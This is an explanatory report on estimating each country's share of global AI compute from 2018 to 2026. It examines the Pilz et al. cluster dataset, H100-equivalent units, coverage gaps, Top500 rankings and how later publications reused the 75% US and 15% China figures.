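# Estimates of Each Country's Share of Global AI Compute, 2018 to 2026

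## What a national share of AI compute measures

AI compute is the total computing capacity of the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and the best-known estimate of how countries divide it, by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, gives the United States about 75% and China 15%. Other methods give China less: about 10%, against 72% for the United States, in the analysis of customs records on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, and about 5% in a count that divides chip sales among the chips' owners. (Epoch AI is a research group that publishes several of the main datasets on the subject. Three of the four authors of the 75% estimate list it as an affiliation, so the figures are less independent than they look.)

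Each share is the capacity of one country's chips divided by the capacity of all the chips in the world, and analysts have to estimate both. Suppose an analyst credits China with 10 units out of a world total of 100, or 10%. If the analyst missed another 10 units in China, the true share is 20 out of 110, or 18%. If the analyst instead missed 25 units in Texas, China's true share is 10 out of 125, or 8%, even though the Chinese count was right.

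### Chips, operations and precision

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The usual examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series, but deciding which other chips count takes some judgment. Pilz and colleagues started from an existing list of machine-learning hardware and checked chips missing from it for features such as low-precision arithmetic, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, and fast memory. Epoch AI's database of chip sales leaves out gaming GPUs, though some people use them for AI work, and sets sales of the L40, a lower-grade Nvidia data-center chip, to zero because there is little information about it (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). Omissions like these make the world total too small, but they distort national shares only if some countries rely on the missing chips more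 than others do.

The usual measure of a chip's capacity is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, reaches about 989 trillion (989 teraFLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers. A thousand H100s total just under one exaFLOP/s, or 10^18 operations per second.

The precision at which chips are rated, such as 16-bit, can greatly change a comparison between countries. Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each value, and fewer bits mean faster arithmetic, usually with more rounding error. The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, can also run at 4 bits, which the H100 cannot. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the US think tank IFP, projected that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 times as much newly made AI compute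 as China in 2026 if Blackwell chips are rated at 8 bits, and 49 times as much if the same chips are rated at 4. IFP mostly used the 8-bit figure because it found no sign that AI companies were yet getting the full 4-bit speed out of Blackwell in training.

To add up different chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's capacity by that of one H100 at a stated precision. You et al. use peak 8-bit operations, so Google's older TPU v3 counts as 0.06 of an H100. Pilz et al. use two methods in the same paper. For national totals, they take a system's speed at the lowest precision its chips support, from 32 bits down to 8, and divide it by the H100's 8-bit speed. For the history of the largest machines, they divide a system's 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed. The second method puts Summit, a US government supercomputer with 27,648 older Nvidia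 chips, at 3,492 H100e. Dividing the same 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed would give about 1,750. Pilz et al. warn that the unit is "not a standardized measurement", and a twofold difference between two H100e totals may come from the choice of precision rather than the number of chips.

Peak FLOP/s is a theoretical maximum. Huawei's Ascend 910C is rated at 780 to 800 teraFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, about 80% of an H100's rating. But *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek concluded the chip performs only 60% as well as an H100. A national share measured in peak FLOP/s therefore tends to overstate the usable compute of a country that relies on such chips.

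### Stock, flow and coverage

A stock is all the capacity in place at a given date, and a flow is what buyers add over a period. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* describes a stock, total capacity, which has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* describes a flow, the compute in chips sold each quarter, which has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

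When capacity grows this fast, a country's share soon depends mostly on how much of the new capacity it receives. If total capacity multiplies by 3.3 in a year, about 70% of it is less than a year old. A country that holds 20 of 100 units and receives 5% of the next year's 230 new units ends the year with 31.5 of 330. Its own capacity has grown by more than half, but its share has fallen from 20% to under 10%, so two estimates made a year apart can differ this much and both be correct.

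Stock figures built from sales can include chips that are not in use. Some chips wait months for a finished data center. Others have already worn out or failed, and You et al., who put the typical lifespan at three to six years, do not subtract them. The error from old chips is probably small in total because recent chips outweigh them, but it would be larger for a country that bought its chips early.

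Coverage is the fraction of real capacity that a dataset has captured. Pilz and colleagues estimate theirs at only 10–20% of the world total. That sounds fatal but need not be. Say two countries have true capacities *a* and *b*, and a dataset captures a fraction *p* of the first and *q* of the second. The second country's measured share is then

*qb* / (*pa* + *qb*)

If *p* and *q* are equal, they cancel, and the measured share is correct however low the coverage is. Unequal coverage distorts the share. For example, if the second country's true share is 20%, and the dataset captures 20% of the first country's capacity but only 10% of the second's, the measured share is 11%. If the two coverage rates are swapped, it is 33%.

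An incomplete dataset can still give accurate national shares if it misses the same fraction of compute in every country, but there is reason to doubt that this holds for China. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is hard to get.

### One pair of countries, three answers

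The choice of unit can change a share more than any of this. Suppose country A has 100,000 H100s and country B has 100,000 H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The two countries have equal shares if we count chips, but A has a larger share if we measure computing power.

Nvidia's product page lists the standard H100 (the SXM version) at 1,979 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, with an asterisk. According to a footnote in an H100 datasheet, Nvidia (2024), the starred figures assume "sparsity", a feature that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero, and are half as high without it. That gives the 989 teraFLOP/s above, and both Pilz and colleagues and You and colleagues also use figures without sparsity. For the H20, Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU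 Has 41% Fewer Cores* lists 148 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits and 296 at 8 bits. IFP compares the same 296 figure with the H100's 8-bit figure without sparsity, so both chips are measured the same way.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory, is 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 and 4.0 for the H20. (Wccftech compares the H20 with a "top solution" at 8 terabytes per second, but that is roughly what two H100 cards of another version reach together.)

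| Measure | Country A: 100,000 H100s | Country B: 100,000 H20s | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 98.9 exaFLOP/s | 14.8 exaFLOP/s | 13% |
| Memory bandwidth | 335,000 TB/s | 400,000 TB/s | 54% |

B's share is again 13% at 8 bits, since both chips run twice as fast as they do at 16 bits. B's 100,000 chips equal about 15,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who forgot the footnote and used the H100's starred 16-bit figure would calculate B's share as only 7%.

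FLOP/s is the better unit for training, the process of building a model, because training keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. IFP treats processing speed as the usual bottleneck in training. Inference, the process of running a finished model, has two stages with different limits. The chip first processes the user's whole input at once, and arithmetic speed is again the limit. It then produces the answer piece by piece. For each piece, it fetches a lot of data from memory and does relatively little arithmetic on it, so memory bandwidth becomes the limit. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that bandwidth matters most when the inputs or outputs are long.

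The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its higher memory bandwidth can make it the better chip for some work. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it runs large language models over 20% faster than the H100, close to its 19% advantage in memory bandwidth.

Bandwidth is also an incomplete measure. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that combines FLOP/s, memory and communication between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× over a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6×.

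The example of A and B is fairly realistic. IFP estimated that by the end of 2025 buyers had installed about 1.46 million H20s worldwide, along with 3.56 million H100s and closely related chips. The H20s make up 29% of that total by count but under 6% by 8-bit FLOP/s. The large datasets from Pilz and colleagues and from You and colleagues both use FLOP/s, so national shares based on them reflect the capacity to train large models better than the capacity to run them. They probably understate China's capacity to run large models, because China has many H20s.

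### Where a chip stands and who owns it

A country's location share is the part of world capacity that is on its territory. Its ownership share is the part that belongs to companies based there, wherever the chips are. If Microsoft installs 10,000 of its own H100s at its data center in Dublin, they add to Ireland's location share and to the United States' ownership share. The gap between the two measures should be widest for the United States, whose ownership share should exceed its location share because its large cloud companies dominate the market for AI data centers abroad. McGuire, writing around the end of 2025, found no evidence that any Chinese company both owned and ran a data center outside China with a large cluster of AI chips, so China's two shares should be close together.

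Neither share shows who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset notes that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use. A Chinese company may rent American chips through the cloud even where export controls bar it from owning them, and those chips count toward neither of China's shares. The shares also do not show whether a government controls the chips. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where companies are headquartered with where the work takes place, across the whole AI supply chain, and argues that neither alone establishes government control.

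### Why there is no official count

A census of AI chips would settle much of this, but nobody can take one because companies have no general duty to report how many they own or where they keep them. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could introduce such a duty. Existing public lists, such as the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, depend on voluntary submissions, and the more detailed commercial databases are closed to public analysis. Chip designers disclose little more. AMD reports its AI chips together with ordinary server processors, and Google does not publish the number of TPUs it buys.

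Even a complete list of sales would not show where the chips are now. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that chip designers often do not sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller first, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Nobody knows how many chips end up somewhere other than their declared destination. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require checks on the location of exported chips, but it was still a proposal as of October 2026.

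Official records can also contradict each other. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion for the same trade.

Analysts therefore work from indirect evidence, mainly of five kinds:

- Announced clusters: company statements, press reports and public lists describe individual groups of linked AI chips, often with their size and location.
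- Chip sales: a designer's revenue divided by an estimated price gives a number of chips, which analysts then assign to buyers.
- Customs records: trade statistics give the value of the chips and servers that cross each border.
- Government statistics: some governments, notably China's, publish totals for their own country's computing power.
- Electric power: the supply to a country's data centers limits how many chips they can run.

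## The count of known GPU clusters

The 75% and 15% shares come from a list of AI computing sites that Pilz and colleagues published in April 2025. They searched public sources for large groups of AI chips, worked out how fast each group could run, and added up the speeds by country. The shares measure existing capacity by location, so a cluster in Texas counts toward the United States no matter who owns or rents it.

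The paper calls these groups AI supercomputers. Epoch AI, which hosts the data, later renamed them GPU clusters because the list includes some machines that could run AI but mostly do other work.

### How the researchers found the clusters

The researchers had no official register of clusters, so they searched the web. A program ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and kept the top 10 to 30 results each time. Other searches went country by country and year by year, using phrases such as "Albania AI supercomputer". All these searches found more than 20,000 websites. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the names and chip counts of any clusters from the text, and the team merged duplicates, leaving about 2,500 candidates. The researchers then gathered more sources on each candidate through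 the AI search service Perplexity and checked the candidates by hand.

The count also includes clusters from existing lists, including the Top500 rankings from 2014 to 2024, Epoch AI's database of notable AI models, results from the MLPerf benchmark and a marketplace for rented GPUs. The Top500 usually gives the number of accelerator cores in a machine but not the number of chips, so the number of chips was calculated by dividing the total cores by the cores per chip.

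For most clusters, the researchers calculated speed by multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of one chip. For others, they used the speed the owner announced. Some announcements are vague. Amazon, for example, described clusters of more than 4,000 A100s, so the researchers had to choose a plausible number.

Two Chinese-speaking analysts ran separate searches for clusters in China and Hong Kong. The paper does not disclose their method, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had lost the relevant information or started serving malware. The public dataset also hides the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures to one significant digit, so a cluster of 15,000 chips is listed as having 20,000. Outsiders therefore cannot check a Chinese entry against its sources, as they can an American one, unless Epoch AI gives them access to the private version.

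The search phrases name three Nvidia chips (the V100, A100 and H100) but no chip from Google or Huawei, and Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that this may slightly raise their coverage of clusters that use those three. Because export controls have barred China from buying the A100 and H100, any resulting bias probably favors the United States. The team is also more likely to have missed clusters announced in languages other than English or Chinese.

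### What counts as one cluster

A cluster in this dataset is all the linked AI chips on one contiguous campus. The researchers considered three other definitions. Counting each building separately would separate chips that work together across several buildings. Grouping chips within a fixed distance, such as two miles, would require exact locations, which the researchers mostly did not have. Treating any set of chips that can train a large model together as one cluster, however far apart they are, would require details of network connections that owners almost never publish.

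The count includes campuses even when there is no proof that their networks are good enough for large training runs, because an owner can upgrade a weak network for roughly 10–20% of the cost of the whole cluster.

The campus rule makes sense for a study of the world's largest machines, the paper's main subject. It fits a national total less well, because a country's chips add to its capacity whether or not they share a campus. The researchers found about 30,000 H20s that the Chinese company DeepSeek probably owns, but left them out because they could not tell whether the chips were all in one place. Amazon announced clusters of 20,000 H100s in 2023 without saying whether each was on one campus. Chinese computing zones often publish a single total for several campuses, which makes the rule hard to apply there.

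A cluster must also be at least 1% as fast as the fastest known cluster on the day it opens. The researchers compare each system's highest speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits. The threshold was below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 and reached 2,000 by March 2025, when the fastest was Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia chips that Elon Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee. A cluster of 1,500 H100s would qualify if it opened in early 2024 but not if it opened in March 2025.

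The count's size threshold excludes small clusters, so it undercounts most in countries that build many of them. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) gives a fixed threshold of 1,000 H100s for clusters that open after 2024, which is easier to meet than a threshold that keeps rising.

### From 825 entries to 470

The full dataset had 825 entries. Pilz and colleagues removed 355 of them before calculating any shares.

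| Reason for removal | Entries removed | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the definition | 99 | 726 |
| Possible duplicate | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly a single campus | 36 | 598 |
| Existence less than "likely" | 15 | 583 |
| Planned, not yet running | 113 | 470 |

Of the 99 entries outside the definition, 85 were too slow. The researchers removed the other 14 for various reasons, such as deciding that a system's chips did not count as AI chips. The remaining 470 include 81 clusters from before 2019. When an owner expanded a cluster, the researchers replaced the old version with the new one from the date of the expansion, to avoid counting the same chips twice.

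The team tried to flag an entry as a possible duplicate if there was more than a 25% chance that it repeated another, so the totals exclude even a cluster that was 70% likely to be separate. This rule guards against double counting but makes the totals too low. It could also distort the national shares, because duplicates are harder to rule out when announcements are vague, and Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips.

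### The March 2025 totals in two units

The paper gives national totals both in 16-bit FLOP/s and in H100-equivalents. The 75% and 15% are shares of 16-bit FLOP/s.

| | 16-bit FLOP/s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 × 10^20 | 850,000 |
| China | 1.9 × 10^20 | 110,000 |
| European Union | 5.6 × 10^19 | 50,000 |
| US lead over China | 4.8 times | 7.7 times |

The text of the paper gives the US lead in H100-equivalents as "almost 9 times", which does not match the paper's own totals. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because the highest ratio it allows is 855,000 divided by 105,000, or about 8.1.

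The gap between 4.8 and 7.7 arises because the paper calculates national totals in H100-equivalents by dividing each system's speed at its lowest precision by the H100's 8-bit speed. An H100 counts as one under this rule. A system with the same 16-bit speed but no listed 8-bit speed counts as only half an H100, because the H100's 8-bit speed is twice its 16-bit speed.

This lowers China's total much more than the United States' total. Dividing the 16-bit totals by the H100's 16-bit speed gives about 920,000 H100-equivalents for the United States and about 190,000 for China. The published totals are 8% lower for the United States and 43% lower for China. Those reductions are about what we would see if roughly 85% of the Chinese capacity in the dataset, but only 15% of the American capacity, got no benefit from 8-bit arithmetic.

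Some of China's loss must be real, because older chips gain little or nothing at 8 bits. But Chinese sources often report a speed without naming the chip or the precision. If the researchers had only one speed for a cluster, their count of its H100-equivalents could be half the true figure. So part of the larger US lead may come from missing information about Chinese clusters rather than from slower chips.

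The choice of unit also changes the shares. On the same date, China has 15% of the known clusters' 16-bit capacity but about 10% of their H100-equivalents, while the United States has about 80% of the H100-equivalents. The H100-equivalent shares are estimates because the paper gives no world total in that unit. They include a reasonable allowance for countries outside the United States, China and the EU, which have only about 5% of the 16-bit capacity and so cannot change the result much.

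Colossus alone has a large effect on these shares. At 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP/s, it is slightly faster than all the Chinese clusters in the dataset combined. Without it, the US share would be about 70% and China's about 19%.

### Which chips are missing

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset's overall coverage is 10–20%. They tested this in several ways, including by comparing the number of chips in the dataset with public estimates of how many exist.

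| Chip | Estimated number made | In the dataset | Coverage given in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1 million | 0 | 0% |
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | over 200,000 | 2,000 | under 1.5% |

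These rates are rough. The estimates of production come mostly from press reports, and analysts disagree by almost a factor of two about the H100. (The H100 rate also looks slightly too high: 830,000 is 18–33% of the estimated number.)

Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China. The paper's summary puts the combined coverage of all three at about 2%, but the counts in the table imply less than 0.2%. Adding DeepSeek's 30,000 H20s would raise the table's figure to nearly 3%, so the summary may include them.

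Across all chip types, the dataset includes 1.2 million of an estimated 9.6 to 13.1 million chips, or 9–12.5%. Its coverage of computing power is probably higher, because the chips it misses are mostly slower. Where the chip type is known, H100s and H200s supply about 77% of the dataset's computing power, so the national shares depend heavily on where those chips are.

Coverage by company is just as uneven. The dataset includes 43% of Meta's H100s, 14–25% of Microsoft's, 5% of Google's and none of Apple's estimated 180,000. For Amazon, the summary gives 10%, but the detailed table shows none. The dataset includes 332,000 of the roughly 1.6 to 1.9 million chips held by the six American companies in the comparison, or about 17–21%. ByteDance and Tencent, the two Chinese companies, reportedly bought 540,000 chips of the H100's generation, of which the dataset includes 8,000, or 1.5%.

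Coverage of China as a whole cannot be as low as the 1.5% in that comparison, because China would then have had almost 13 million H100-equivalents in March 2025, more than the world's entire stock. The researchers also found many Chinese clusters for which they knew the speed but not the chip, and a comparison of chip counts leaves those out. They did find two Tencent clusters, but could not learn the speed or hardware of either.

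### Which way the gaps push the US share

Some gaps in the dataset make the US share too low. Google uses its TPUs itself and has little reason to publicize them. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design chips for their own use, and the dataset includes very few of those chips. Most large cloud companies are American, so much of this missing capacity is probably in the United States. Governments, however, tend to announce their supercomputers, so coverage is better where these make up much of the total. This probably makes the shares of Europe and Japan too high.

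Other gaps make the US share too high. The count is missing nearly all the chips that Nvidia made for China. Chinese owners may hide clusters to avoid American sanctions, especially if the chips were smuggled. The United States put several Chinese supercomputing centers on a trade blacklist after announcements of new machines in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and China stopped submitting systems to the Top500 in 2022.

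A rough calculation shows how far the dataset's two largest known gaps, TPUs and Nvidia's chips for China, offset each other. Measured by 16-bit performance, the dataset contains about 1.23 million H100-equivalents. The roughly 3.9 million missing TPUs would add just over a million more if they were all as fast as the TPU v4, the most common TPU in the dataset, which equals about 0.27 of an H100. A million missing H20s would add about 150,000, and the missing A800s and H800s would add roughly 60,000 to 200,000, depending on the mix.

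| Chips added to the dataset | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 16% |
| Missing TPUs, all placed in the US | 87% | 8% |
| Missing China-market chips | 58–64% | 28–34% |
| Both | 75–79% | 16–21% |

Correcting only one gap either halves China's share or roughly doubles it, depending on the gap, but the shares stay close to their original values if we correct both. I would not rely on this heavily, but it helps explain how a dataset with such large gaps could give reasonable estimates.

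The result also depends on where the TPUs are. If a third of them are outside the United States, the US share after both corrections is only 62–65%. The correction for China may be too large, because some of the "missing" chips could be in Chinese clusters that the dataset already counts by speed alone.

### Why the authors trust the split

Pilz and colleagues argue that the national split is "broadly representative" even though coverage varies so much by company and chip. They think the country shares are reliable because they could check them against other data. They do not analyze the split by company or chip type, which they consider too sensitive to gaps in coverage, though an appendix lists shares by chip type with a warning that they are probably not representative.

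The shares would be correct if the dataset covered the same fraction of every country's compute. The main check on this is that its Chinese clusters add up to 10–20% of the market research firm IDC's estimate of China's total, about the same as the dataset's estimated coverage of the world.

But a coverage range of 10–20% allows very different national shares. Suppose the dataset covers 10% of American capacity, 20% of Chinese capacity and 15% of everyone else's. The true shares would then be about 84% for the United States and 9% for China. If we swap the American and Chinese rates, the shares become 63% and 27%. Both cases fit the paper's coverage estimates. The paper found no reliable national total for any country except China, so the same check was not possible for the United States.

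Another check tests whether the dataset includes clusters that could have carried out the largest known AI training runs. About half of the 25 largest runs have a confirmed or plausible match. For the 25 largest Chinese runs, the share is about two-thirds, so the dataset's coverage of China looks slightly better on this check.

This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the researchers had already used the same list of models to find clusters, and some entries come only from a report about the training run. Without those entries, the matches fall to 9 of 25 worldwide and 12 of 25 in China. Several of the Chinese matches are versions of Alibaba's Qwen model and may have used the same cluster. Training runs that draw public attention also provide little evidence about the many clusters that only serve users.

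I think the checks support a large American lead. The United States has at least twice China's capacity in every case above, except when we add the missing Chinese chips and ignore the missing TPUs, and even then it stays ahead. The checks are much weaker evidence that China's share is 15% rather than, say, 10% or 25%.

The paper itself expresses doubt about the data for earlier years. China's share in the dataset reached about 40% at the start of 2022, which may have been real or a result of low coverage.

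### How later publications use the figure

In their abstract, Pilz and colleagues report shares of the performance "in our dataset" as of March 2025. Epoch AI gives the same rounded figures in a website summary dated May 2025, about three-quarters for the United States and 15% for China, but describes them as shares of "global GPU cluster performance". Many later publications use Epoch AI's wording, and some also change the date.

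*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, keeps the May 2025 date in its introduction. It says that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil, which misstates a share of computing speed as a share of the number of clusters. The original paper makes the same mistake in one of its headings. Later, the report gives the US share as around 75% "in 2025".

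MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter from February, puts the share that the United States "currently controls" at about 75% and labels the data "2025-26 estimates". If world capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it roughly tripled between March 2025 and the newsletter's publication, so about two-thirds of the capacity in place by then would have been too new for the original count. The word "controls" is also a problem, because the dataset assigns clusters to countries by location. MUFG credits both Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, but the Federal Reserve's figures come from Epoch AI's data.

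Staff at the Federal Reserve have used the dataset at least twice. Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, puts the United States' share at 74%, China's at 14% and the EU's at 4.8%, using data through July 2025. Haag cautions that figures for high-end compute in China are unreliable and that smuggling may make them too low.

The data behind Haag's chart give different shares, 64% for the United States and 21% for China. For July 2025, the Federal Reserve's *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies, Accessible Data* (2025) lists 1,120 exaFLOP/s for the United States and 359 for China, out of a world total of about 1,750.

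The likely reason is that the chart includes entries that Pilz and colleagues remove. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a later note by de Soyres, Haag and two other Federal Reserve economists (2026), draws on the same database, and a footnote describes the totals as the sum of all systems in it. Epoch AI recommends a processed version that leaves out doubtful entries and possible duplicates. The Federal Reserve's total for China in March 2025 is almost twice the one in the original paper, while its total for the United States is only about 23% higher. If removed entries account for most of these differences, the strict filters reduce China's total by a much larger proportion than the American total. Later additions to the dataset and the rounding of Chinese entries could also explain some of the differences.

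Part of the American excess looks like double counting. In the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*, the US total rises by 100 exaFLOP/s in September 2024, about the combined speed of 100,000 H100s. It then rises by 198 exaFLOP/s in February 2025, exactly the speed of the complete Colossus. The September increase was probably the first half of Colossus, in which case the series counts that half twice.

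By the time of the second note, the US total for July 2025 had grown to 1,401 exaFLOP/s, mostly because of 273 exaFLOP/s of new capacity dated to that month. China's total was still 359 exaFLOP/s, so the US share became 69% and China's 18%.

| Publication | Date given for the data | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
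| Haag, text | through July 2025 | 74% | 14% |
| Federal Reserve, data for Haag's chart | July 2025 | 64% | 21% |
| Federal Reserve, data for the second note | July 2025 | 69% | 18% |
| MUFG | 2025–26 | 75% | 15% |

These publications all rely on one dataset, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. China's share can range from 14% to 21% depending on which entries an analyst adds up. Some reuses of the data depart much further from the original. Voronoi, a data graphics site, credits ten countries with a combined 79 million H100-equivalents in operation, a total that makes sense only if it includes planned clusters.

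### Updates since May 2025

Epoch AI kept adding to the dataset after May 2025, but its published national shares stayed the same. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), the dataset's web page, gives 6 September 2025 as the date of the last update but still dates the national shares to May 2025 and the coverage estimate to March 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists a further update on 13 March 2026.

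The additions seem to have been uneven. In the Federal Reserve's data, China's total does not change between February and July 2025, though China surely installed some AI chips in those months. The American total rose by a quarter between March and July. A copy of the dataset downloaded on 22 December 2025 has the same July figure for China that Haag used in October. A share calculated from these later versions therefore compares newer American data with older Chinese data.

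By April 2026, Epoch AI had marked its *GPU clusters* dataset as "deprecated", meaning that it no longer recommends the dataset for current use. Epoch AI directs readers to a newer database of individual data centers, which it builds from satellite images and permits. As of September 2026, the new database covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute at 86 sites, compared with 10–20% for the old one.

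The 75% and 15% shares are from March 2025, 21 months ago. If capacity has kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it was then only about an eighth of what it is in December 2026.

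## Supercomputer rankings and the shares of 2018 to 2022

In 2018 the Top500, a ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers published every June and November since 1993, was the main public record of how large computers were divided among countries. On the June 2018 list, the United States had 38.2% of the combined speed and China had 29.1%, but China had more machines, with 206 against 124. The United States still led in speed and China in number of machines in November 2018, according to Top500, and in November 2019, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics.

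| List | Systems in China | Systems in the US | China's share of speed | US share of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 206 (41%) | 124 (25%) | 29.1% | 38.2% |
| November 2018 | 227 (45%) | 109 (22%) | 31% | 38% |
| November 2019 | 227 (45%) | 118 (24%) | 31.9% | 37.8% |

American machines on the November 2018 list were, on average, about two and a half times as fast as Chinese ones. Much of that difference came from two new machines at US national laboratories, Summit and Sierra. Without them, the US would probably have stayed behind China on speed as well, since it had only just regained that lead, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2018).

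### A benchmark built for science

The Top500 ranks machines by their speed on Linpack, a test that solves a very large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. The score is a measured speed, so it is lower than the theoretical peak that the cluster data use. Owners have to run the test and submit the result to be listed.

Scientific simulations often need 64-bit precision, but AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Pilz and colleagues explain that this used to matter little because a machine that was fast at one precision was usually fast at the others. That changed when chip designers added circuits for low-precision matrix arithmetic. Microsoft's Eagle, which uses H100s, is only 27% faster than Japan's Fugaku on the 64-bit Linpack benchmark but almost seven times as fast at 8 bits, because Fugaku has no GPUs or similar chips.

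Voluntary entry is the larger problem for measuring AI compute. A Linpack run occupies a machine and its engineers when they could be training a model or serving customers. A company that wants publicity can write a blog post instead and leave the number and size of its clusters vague so that competitors learn little. The ten fastest machines in TOP500's *November 2018* (2018) all belonged to government laboratories or public research centers.

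Companies sometimes enter the rankings, as Eagle shows, but Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) reports that most large cloud companies still do not. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that if they did, the current number one "would not crack the top five".

### China stops submitting

In 2022 the list lost much of its value for comparing the United States with China. A Chinese scientist involved in the ranking said that the country's supercomputing institutions had "halted indefinitely" their submissions, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. The scientist blamed trade frictions with the United States, which had by then put at least 12 Chinese supercomputing organizations on an export blacklist. A single US rule in April 2021 added seven organizations, four of them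 national supercomputing centers (Federal Register, 2021). In 2022 the Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, warned that companies that did well in the ranking might face harsher sanctions.

Reuters dates the stop to 2023. The two dates may describe different stages, because a geographer quoted in the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500* said some Chinese universities were still sending data to ranking bodies in 2022. The Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES noted that by June 2023 China was adding no new machines to the rankings.

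China's older machines stayed on the list until faster ones pushed them off. China still had 173 systems in mid-2022, more than any other country, but only 30 by June 2026, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). The decline shows how few results China submitted and is very weak evidence of how many computers it built.

Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500, said that China had at least three supercomputers that were not on the list, with speeds of 1.3 to 1.7 exaFLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*. Three such machines would total 3.9 to 5.1 exaFLOP/s. In China's official ranking for 2024, the top 100 machines combined totaled only 1.4 exaFLOP/s.

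### LineShine and the June 2026 list

China returned to the top of the ranking in 2026. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, state that a Chinese machine called LineShine ranked first on the June 2026 list at 2.198 exaFLOP/s. That is correct: TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) gives the same rank and speed, and places the machine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen. (The Shenzhen center is one of the four that the United States blacklisted in April 2021.)

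TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) puts the list's combined performance at 18.74 exaFLOP/s, of which LineShine alone supplies 11.7%. This is not a share of AI compute. LineShine uses only general-purpose processors (CPUs), with no accelerators, and on a test that allows lower precision it came fourth with 7.92 exaFLOP/s, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The American machine El Capitan reached 16.7 exaFLOP/s on that test. Colossus, the largest cluster in the 2025 count, has a 16-bit peak of 198 exaFLOP/s, 25 times LineShine's score on the lower-precision test. Measured scores are always below peaks, but the difference is far too small to explain that gap.

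Prabhakar and colleagues list LineShine under "Infrastructure for AI Compute", but caution that a place in a ranking does not show that a machine is suited to training models. One entry also does not mean that China has resumed regular reporting. LineShine was still first on the November 2026 list, and TOP500 (2026) said that no other big Chinese system had appeared.

### China's share in the cluster data

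The list of AI clusters behind the 75% and 15% figures also covers earlier years, and its shares for those years differ widely from the Top500's. For the start of 2019, it puts the United States at about 70% and China at about 20%. A Top500 list from weeks earlier put them at 38% and 31%.

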